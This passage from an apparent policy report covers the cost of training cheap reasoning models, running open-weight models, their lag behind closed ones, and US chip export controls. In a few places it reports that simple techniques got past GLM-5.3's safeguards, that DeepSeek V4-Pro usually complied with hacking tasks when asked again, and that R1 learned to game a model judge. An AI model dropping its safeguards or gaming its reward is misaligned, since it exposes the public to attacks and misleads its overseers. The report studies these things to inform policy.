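The table compares each claimed price with the compute used to train the base model. The estimates for the Qwen models are scaled down from the one for Qwen2.5-72B in proportion to size, which assumes that Alibaba trained the whole family on the same amount of text. Their costs assume a price of $2.50 per H100-hour and chips running at 35% of their peak speed. The figure for V3-Base is DeepSeek's own for pretraining.

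| Project | Claimed price | Source of the reasoning | Base model | Compute in the base model (FLOP) | Rent for that compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | Mostly its own attempts | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.3 million |
| TinyZero | Under $30 | Its own attempts | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | about 4 × 10²³ | about $0.7 million |
| Sky-T1 | About $450 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | about 4 × 10²⁴ | about $8 million |
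| s1 | None given (about $17) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | about 4 × 10²⁴ | about $8 million |

Renting the chips to train NovaSky's base model would have cost about 17,000 times NovaSky's $450. The table also leaves out the compute that Alibaba and Google used to train the models that generated the reasoning traces.

The marginal cost of a training run is the extra cost of doing that run when the base model, the data and the recipe are already available. The total cost also includes the base model, the experiments that found the recipe, the failed runs, the staff, and the chips if the developer owns them.

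Both figures are correct, but people often use the marginal cost to answer a question about the total. Someone who has downloaded Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct can build Sky-T1 for $450 because Alibaba already paid to develop the base model. A company that didn't use anyone else's model would have to pay for that development too. When the base model is public, the marginal cost is therefore the relevant figure for judging who could misuse a published method.

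### What DeepSeek's figures count

DeepSeek's prices attracted the most attention, and its published figures are detailed enough to check. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. The total is 2.788 million chip-hours, which costs $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, for about two months.

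The hours are plausible for a model of this size. Training 37 billion active weights on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. Spread over the pretraining hours, that is about 340 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, almost exactly what Meta's chips averaged on Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek used about an eleventh as many chip-hours as Meta because its model needed about an eleventh as much calculation. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.5 million hours from its own formulas and concludes that DeepSeek's design follows the known scaling laws. Sanderson and colleagues note that some people still doubt DeepSeek's numbers. Checks like these can show that the numbers are consistent, but not that they are true.

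DeepSeek says that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and the experiments that tested its designs and data. If those took nine times as much compute as the final run, as estimated for OpenAI, the total would be about $56 million. A developer that bought 2,048 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would pay about $61 million, though it could use them for years. The figure also excludes staff pay. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so a hundred of them would cost at least $10 million a year. These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together, but each is larger than $5.576 million.

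DeepSeek priced R1 separately, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800-hours, creating fine-tuning examples took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 per hour, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000. The reinforcement learning ran on 512 chips for less than twelve days altogether. The price leaves out V3-Base and trials on a smaller 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips and did not price.

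Adding R1's cost to V3's gives about $5.9 million. The two budgets are hard to separate, because DeepSeek used answers from an early model in the R1 series to improve the finished V3. V3's accounts do not include the cost of training that early model.

In their September 2026 advisory, the US agencies object that the $5.6 million omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distilling American models, Help Net Security reported. DeepSeek says that it pretrained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from other models. It concedes that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek's statement covers only pretraining, so it leaves open whether the company used American models in later stages.

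Such data would probably cost little. DeepSeek's 800,000 fine-tuning examples for R1 total about 4.3 billion tokens. Even if DeepSeek had bought them from an American company at an assumed $15 per million tokens, it would have paid only about $65,000. The objection is stronger if the "true cost" includes what the American company spent to train the model that wrote the answers. DeepSeek would not have paid that cost, just as NovaSky did not pay to train Qwen. By that measure, the agencies are right that $5.6 million would not be enough without American models to learn from.

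### Whether cheap copies keep up

These projects reached the level of o1-preview in mathematics about four months after its release, but o1-preview was no longer the best model. When s1 scored 56.7% on the AIME, o1 had already scored 74.4% and R1 79.8%. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train a version of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, which reached 72.6% after learning from 800 times as many examples as s1. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on only 1,000 examples could match it.

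The size of the base model also limits how well a copy performs. DeepSeek trained Qwen models of several sizes on R1's answers, and according to Epoch AI they scored 69.7% on AIME at 14 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion and 28.9% at 1.5 billion. Someone with only enough hardware for a very small model can buy the same examples but will end up with a much weaker model.

Reinforcement learning also became more expensive after R1. MiniMax used 258,000 H800-hours on it for M1, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), compared with 147,000 for everything DeepSeek added to V3-Base. The $0.53 million price quoted for M1's reinforcement learning omits more than R1's price did. Before that stage, MiniMax trained an earlier model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. With 46 billion active weights, that training took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $3.3 million of H800 time at $2 per hour.

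OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, although it uses only 5 billion weights for each token. Pretraining such a model on 15 trillion tokens, about as much text as Meta and DeepSeek used, would take about 360,000 H100-hours at 35% of peak speed. If OpenAI used a similar amount of text, most of the remaining 1.7 million hours probably went to later training. That would be more than ten times the compute that DeepSeek added for R1. The estimate is rough, because OpenAI may have used more text or run its chips less efficiently.

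The gap at the frontier is probably much wider. R1's 147,000 GPU-hours amount to about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP at the speed of DeepSeek's pretraining run. If xAI used even a tenth of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning, that would be about 270 times as much as R1.

Longer tasks raise the cost further. A program can check a mathematics answer almost instantly, but DeepSeek wrote that testing software took so long that it had not used large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering, so R1 improved little over V3 on those tasks. Writing has no reliable automatic check. When DeepSeek used another model as the judge, R1 could learn to earn high scores without getting better, so the company kept that stage short. TinyZero and s1 worked on puzzles and exam questions, which are the easiest cases for both recipes.

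In 2026, distillation still substantially reduced the compute followers needed, but not by enough to make up for a large shortage of chips. In April, Epoch AI judged that training on a frontier model's answers could bring a company close to the frontier across many skills with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It expects much larger savings for a company that wants only one narrow ability. As an upper bound for one kind of saving, it cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many tokens.

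The cheap projects of 2025 suggest that a small team can add one narrow ability to a model if a program can check the answers or a stronger model can supply them. They are much weaker evidence that the same team could build a general assistant as good as the best available.

### Methods without weights

Two other models in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, both with 70 billion parameters, show how much the published weights contributed. Swiss institutions trained Apertus-70B from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, using 4,096 H200s and about 6 million chip-hours. The SEA-LION team, which builds models for South-East Asian languages, instead adapted a Llama model of the same size. They trained it on another 200 billion tokens and about 17 million question-and-answer pairs, using about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly one-eightieth as many. The projects had different aims, so the resulting models aren't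 equivalent. But both teams had the same published literature, and their compute differed mainly because the SEA-LION team also had Meta's weights.

Cheap reasoning models such as Sky-T1 and s1 start from an existing base model. NovaSky trained Sky-T1 on eight H100s in less than a day, but training its base model on those chips would have taken more than 40 years, even if they had enough memory. A team with eight chips and no base model weights would have had little use for the recipe for Sky-T1 or s1.

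DeepSeek's V3 is the closest of these cases to a test of methods alone, because DeepSeek trained the base model itself. The company combined published techniques with its own and used 2,048 chips, almost the same as the 2,000 GPUs that LeCun thought a rogue actor would need. That supports the optimists' claim that someone working from the literature still needs a large cluster, at least for a model of V3's standard in late 2024. It also shows that one company could train such a model in two months on chips designed to comply with American export rules.

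The low prices therefore show that a published algorithm is cheap to use once somebody also publishes a good base model, not that published algorithms are enough to make a strong model. If developers stopped releasing stronger base models, small teams could no longer make cheap copies that kept up with the frontier. They could still retrain the base models already released, using any better recipe that researchers published later.

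## Running a model whose weights are public

Someone who downloads a finished model needs chips only to run it, so chip scarcity matters only if running it also takes many chips. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it.

### How running costs compare with training costs

By the earlier rules of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token and running the model takes about 2, so

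*tokens processed before running costs as much as training ≈ 3 × training tokens*

Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its users would have to process about 47 trillion to use as much compute as its training did. One person processing 200,000 tokens a day would need more than 600,000 years. A popular service reaches that total quickly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day across all the models it offers. Inference is therefore a huge expense for a company with millions of customers and almost nothing for one person. Reinforcement learning adds to the compute used in training, so someone who only downloads the model avoids even more.

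Barnett's proposed agreement between states would let people keep running today's models, because he does not consider any of them catastrophically dangerous. If a developer released a model that was, governments would have to find and monitor even the small clusters able to run it. He thinks this might be prohibitively difficult, and that preventing such a model from being trained would be far easier.

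### How many chips hold the weights

A chip reads the weights again for every token it produces, so they have to sit in its own fast memory. The space they take up follows a simple rule:

*memory for the weights = parameters × bytes per parameter*

A weight in the 16-bit format common in training takes two bytes. Developers can use quantisation to round it to 8 bits, or one byte, and often to 4 bits, or half a byte.

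Barnett gives a file size of one terabyte for the top open models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding that file takes 13 of them, or seven if every weight is rounded to half as many bits. A working system needs more, partly because it must also store the key-value cache, which holds data about the text processed so far. The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide*, for a Moonshot AI model with about a trillion parameters, gives 16 H200s or H20s as the smallest practical cluster at 8 bits per weight. Eight H200s are enough for a later version at 4 bits.

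The largest open models have since outgrown Barnett's figure. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its page for the model lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. Storing them takes 1.4 terabytes, or 18 H100s before any working memory. At $2.50 per chip-hour, those chips would cost $45 an hour to rent. The model uses only 104 billion weights for each token, but the chips have to hold all of them because the next token may need different ones. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, says no single server can run Kimi K3 and that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a commercial service. But the model's page on Dell's download site lists as compatible a Dell server with Nvidia's B300, a newer chip with much more memory.

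Rounding lowers quality somewhat, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 16-bit number about 65,000. The error in each weight is small, but the errors add up across billions of weights. Moonshot AI limited the loss by also rounding the weights during fine-tuning, so that training could correct for the errors. It reports that K3 scored 93.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so 4 bits can be enough for a strong model. Moonshot gives no score for an unrounded version, so the size of the loss is unknown. Epoch AI warns that harsher rounding reduces quality noticeably more, and that moving part of a model into a computer's ordinary memory makes it much slower.

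Small models fit on gaming hardware. Epoch AI uses 0.54 bytes per parameter for typical 4-bit models, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes. Epoch adds about 7 gigabytes for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 for the software. The total of about 25 gigabytes fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 and costs under $2,500, but slightly exceeds the 24 on the older RTX 4090. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens would need about 16 gigabytes for its cache, bringing the total to 34, too much even for the RTX 5090. To fit the card, users can shrink the cache or choose a model with about 25 billion parameters.

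### How far open weights trail the best closed models

The strongest models are closed, so users of open weights give up some capability. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a slightly shorter lag of around three months.

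With such a short lag, a follower could get Grok 4's abilities sooner than the earlier estimates implied. A follower with 750 H100s would have needed one to five years to be able to train an equal model. But Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, six and a half months after Grok 4 came out, and it scored 148.2 on Epoch's index against Grok 4's 147.4. Both scores have margins of error of several points, and Epoch calls its estimate of Grok 4's training compute speculative. Even so, anybody with a server or two could run a model of roughly that standard long before they could afford to train one.

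Government testers have found somewhat longer lags. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, as similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) focused on hacking, where an open model without safeguards could do obvious harm. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

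AISI also ran the models against simulated company networks, where an attacker has to complete a long series of steps without help. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected company. It estimates the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

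The testers cautioned that open models might not soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. The first evidence supported them, as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. Then Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

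On that test, an open model caught up in about four months. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so a more independent figure is useful. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, an October 2026 study for Epoch AI, Barry combined several hacking tests and estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

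In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on graduate-level science questions in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. The lag was about 7 months on two knowledge tests and 12 months when people compared the models' answers. Epoch suspects the real lag is somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to popular tests. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies that runs to late October 2026, includes no newer measure for a single consumer card.

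| What the testers compared | Tester | Lag of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| General index, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | CAISI | about 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 to 5 months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | AISI | almost 7 months |
| Combined hacking tests, GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Models that fit on one consumer card, August 2025 | Epoch AI | 6 to 12 months |

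### Why running a model can still take many chips

Fitting one copy of a model in memory is only the minimum requirement for running it. A reasoning model does better on hard problems when it writes more tokens, and an agent that works for hours reads and writes many. Epoch AI found that the average length of reasoning models' answers was growing fivefold a year. Somala's *Ban the H20*, a March 2025 guest article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that reasoning models, agents and automated research have made inference a main source of AI progress, and that American policy paid too much attention to training.

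Barnett suggests that if a model became dangerous only when it spent an enormous number of tokens on a problem, it would be dangerous only on a large cluster, and governments might already be monitoring those. But he calls this speculative, and a modest number of extra tokens could instead make a seemingly safe model dangerous.

AISI's tests show how many tokens a difficult attack can take. One simulated network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until the eleventh, and then stalled. More tokens did not get it further, though AISI can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

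AISI estimated that a full attempt, at 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices, compared with about $85 with either Claude model. Token prices are hardly an obstacle for a single determined attacker.

The cost matters more to someone who wants many agents at once. If an attacker runs a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters stored at half a byte each, on eight H100s, the weights take up 336 of the 640 gigabytes of memory and the software takes about 17. By Epoch's figures, the remaining 287 gigabytes would hold the cache for about 40 agents with 8,000 tokens each, or 17 with 20,000.

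The chips could calculate fast enough for all forty agents. In tests of vLLM, a program for running open models, Kimi K3 produced 118 tokens a second for each user on Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Forty agents at that speed would need 4,700 tokens a second. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, so each token takes 74 billion FLOP, and eight H100s at 35% of their peak could produce about 37,000 tokens a second. This estimate leaves out the work of reading new text, but it suggests that memory runs out well before calculating speed does. Somala makes the same point about long texts, noting that the H20, which Nvidia designed to meet American export rules, calculates more slowly than the H100 but beats it at some inference work because it has more and faster memory.

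On these assumptions, 750 H100s, or 93 servers with eight chips each, could run about 1,600 to 3,700 agents. DeepSeek's method for shrinking the cache would allow more, and longer texts would allow fewer. An estimate based on prices is lower. Kumari reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 took eight hours to combine two known flaws into a working attack, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Renting one H100 for eight hours at $2.50 an hour costs about the same, which implies roughly one agent per chip, or 750 agents in total. The seller's profit probably accounts for part of the difference.

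Either way, the owner of one server could run at most a few dozen capable agents, and the owner of 750 chips could run hundreds or a few thousand. The leading companies have enough chips to run the millions of automated researchers that Chan and colleagues foresee.

Companies with a popular model also run short of compute. Less than two days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had nearly filled its capacity, NDTV reported. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says worldwide demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of compute for inference. If that continues, prices could rise, and running thousands of agents would become harder for anyone without their own chips.

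A compute shortage does not shut out small customers, however. Fireworks processes 40 trillion tokens a day, 400,000 times what AISI allowed for one attempt on its simulated network. An attacker who rented enough inference for one such attempt would be a tiny customer. A hosting company can refuse service to a customer it suspects, but it can't see what people do with the same weights on their own machines.

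### Harms that need one copy and harms that need thousands

For some kinds of misuse, one copy of the model is enough. A person who wants advice on making a weapon might ask a hundred questions. If each exchange took 20,000 tokens, all hundred would take two million, which would cost about $1 at the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2. A model on a home computer could answer the same questions more slowly. Limits on inference would not prevent this kind of misuse, which depends only on whether the model can help and whether it will.

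Open models offer little protection on the second question. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that no company can enforce safeguards on a downloaded copy. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but usually complied when the testers asked again. These results don't show how much a model's advice would help a beginner in, say, biology, where the work depends on skills and materials that tokens can't supply.

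Hacking gives the clearest evidence that a few copies can do widespread harm. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. Each cost roughly $1,000, enough to rent eight H100s for about two days. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords.

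Firefox has 200 million users, and an attacker who has built one such exploit can use it against any of them who has not yet installed the update. The attacker does not have to run the model again for each victim, so scarce compute limits finding the attack but not repeating it. Defenders can also use the model cheaply to find flaws, but users remain exposed until they install the fix.

Other operations need the model to work separately on every target. An agent that breaks into a company has to explore that company's network, and a fraudster's model has to keep up a conversation with each victim. The number of chips does limit these operations, and the limit is tighter when each target takes more tokens. The table uses the prices above to compare four operations, assuming that each $2.50 spent pays for one H100-hour and that the work divides evenly among the chips. Conversations may cost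 several times more than the table shows, because the model writes a larger share of the tokens in them.

| Operation | Price | Time on eight H100s | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Firefox attack | $1,000 | 2 days | half an hour |
| One million conversations of 20,000 tokens | $9,200 | 19 days | 5 hours |
| Attacks on 10,000 networks, 100 million tokens each | $460,000 | 2.6 years | 10 days |
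| 1,000 agents working without a break for a year | $22 million | about 130 years | 16 months |

These are the costs of an attempt, which may fail. GLM-5.2 used up its tokens without completing AISI's simulated attack. "Mass" operations also differ widely in how much compute they need. Someone with a single server could run a million scripted conversations, even at ten times the cost estimated in the table. Scarce inference is a much greater barrier to breaking into thousands of separate networks, and most of all to automated research, which also needs chips for experiments.

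A terrorist cell that wants advice or a single browser attack needs almost no hardware, but a state that wants to automate its research needs a lot of it.

The fall in running prices that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured is also loosening the limits on small groups. If prices fell another tenfold, eight H100s could carry out the attacks on 10,000 networks in about three months.

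## How access to advanced chips is controlled and where it fails

Scarce chips can limit what people do with a published method or a downloaded model only if somebody decides who gets the chips. No single authority makes that decision, but the United States, with help from a few allies, controls access through the companies that design the chips, make them, supply the machines and memory for them, and house them in data centres. Each kind of company can withhold something different.

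### Who can withhold what

Nvidia designs most AI chips and could refuse to sell them, but China can replace the designs more easily than any other part of the supply chain. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip, is only slightly weaker than Nvidia's H200 in calculating speed and memory, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). However, Huawei has trouble getting enough of these chips made.

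American rules limit who can have advanced chips made at TSMC in Taiwan. A foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has approval or the foundry can show otherwise. The United States can impose this requirement on a Taiwanese company through its foreign direct product rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that the rule extends American controls to certain foreign goods that incorporate American technology. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on such technology.

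Huawei relies on Chinese foundries, mainly SMIC, which lack the best lithography machines. The American and Dutch governments have blocked the sale of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet machines, which ASML still sells to China. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

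Memory is a separate obstacle. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor so the processor can read a model's weights quickly. American and South Korean companies lead in making it. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued in December of that year by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, restricted its sale to China. Chinese producers make an older generation of this memory and planned to ship a newer one by 2026. But 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

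The last point of control is the data centre, whose operator can turn customers away. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI data cited in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* An H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. American law covers American cloud companies directly, but it covers an operator in Malaysia or Norway mainly through the chips the operator buys.

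This concentration makes new chips much easier to control than old ones. Barnett thinks tracking chip production would be considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but even a small untracked share could be enough for a large training run. Smuggled chips may also leave no formal records.

### American rules since 2022

The first controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips above set performance levels and of equipment for making advanced chips. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them. It also barred companies from sending restricted chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The department did not say whether that included a Chinese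 company renting such chips from a foreign data centre.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these controls assume three abilities they do not provide. Officials would have to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when somebody diverts it through a third country, and stop restricted buyers from getting the same compute by renting it or connecting many weaker chips. The main gaps in the controls correspond closely to these three abilities.

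In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). It would have sorted countries into tiers with different limits on chip purchases and placed the first export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule was never enforced, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

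A year later, the same administration loosened the controls on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China from a "presumption of denial" to case-by-case review. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

TPP is the official measure of a chip's power:

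*TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits in each number*

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 16,000. The H200 calculates at about the same speed, and its main improvement is larger and faster memory.

Few H200s seem to have reached China by this route. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying them, to protect its own chip industry. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia had stopped selling them there by early December 2026, although weaker chips still brought the company $2.4 billion in China in the quarter that ended in October.

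Chatham House, a British policy institute, objects that such reversals make planning hard for the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese companies in the supply chain. In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), it also accuses both administrations of treating chips as a permanent chokepoint, even though better algorithms keep reducing how many chips a developer needs.

### The rule on rented chips

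The interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* came into force on 19 November 2026. It extends the controls on owning chips to cover renting time on them. Because the rule is interim final, it applies while the Commerce Department takes comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a restricted company with more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 750 H100s or H200s). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm Katten, lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres that share work over a network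 count together towards the limit, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one customer's work among them.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. A data centre that starts renting out more than the limit to a restricted company needs a licence for that change of use, even if the chips were bought years earlier and the current owner had no part in the original purchase. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule text quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

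Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. According to the National Law Review (2026), they should keep records of a data centre's checks on its clients and of who owns those clients. If a data centre won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. The rule also covers restricted companies that rent through intermediaries and, according to Katten, customers from elsewhere that train models on a restricted company's behalf.

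Computing used only to run commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, is exempt. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify.

The rule has a separate part for countries where officials see a high risk of diversion. Anyone shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whoever the buyer is, unless the buyer has an American parent and the exporter files monthly reports. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries in this position. Their treatment varies a great deal, and the United Arab Emirates, for example, gets a presumption of approval.

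The rule also narrows the ways foundries can show that an advanced chip is not meant for data centres, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal removes the export control on model weights, so the remaining restrictions apply almost entirely to hardware.

It is too early to know whether the rule will work, and its legal basis is open to challenge. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the bureau used to advise companies that the export regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it the power to regulate remote access, apparently assuming it needed one. It now says that the ban has applied since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that this would surprise many companies in China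 and South-East Asia that thought renting was lawful. The rule also doesn't explain how officials will judge applications case by case, or what happens to an operator that applies and gets no answer within the 90 days.

A company that stays just below the rule's 750-chip limit can't train a frontier model on rented chips, but it can train a capable older one or adapt a published base model. Running at 35% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about 60 years to match Grok 4's estimated training compute and about four and a half years to match Llama 3.1 405B's. They could match the pretraining of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. The 147,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek used to turn the V3 base model into R1 would take them eight days. As compute requirements fall, the same limit allows stronger models every year.

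### Smuggled chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, or somewhat fewer if it also had to cover the rest of the server.

Malaysia is only one route for diverted chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the diverted or missing chips reported in indictments and press investigations and reached nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Much smuggling goes undetected, so the true total is probably higher. Epoch's median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

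If the median estimate is right and one developer had all the chips in one place, it could do three or four training runs of Grok 4's size at once. In practice many buyers share the chips, but a company of DeepSeek's size in 2024, which used 2,048 chips for its main run, would need only a tiny fraction of this flow.

American prosecutors have charged people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Before those charges, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The United States, Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether chips linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, went to China. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia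 stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

Smuggling responds to enforcement. When the US threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export AI chips, and 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has few staff to enforce the controls, and *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, described cracking down on smuggling as almost impossible with the bureau's resources. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their tips, according to *Chips smuggling bill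 clears US Senate*.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies rented the best American chips without breaking the rules as most people understood them. Tencent has a deal to use chips owned by the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of top Nvidia chips in Norway, though most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there with eight chips each, or about 2,400 chips, which is over three times the new limit.

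Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent, because cloud providers do not publish the figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that Chinese companies rented close to half of all the advanced AI compute sold since 2022. But even the lower figure matches the median estimate of smuggled compute.

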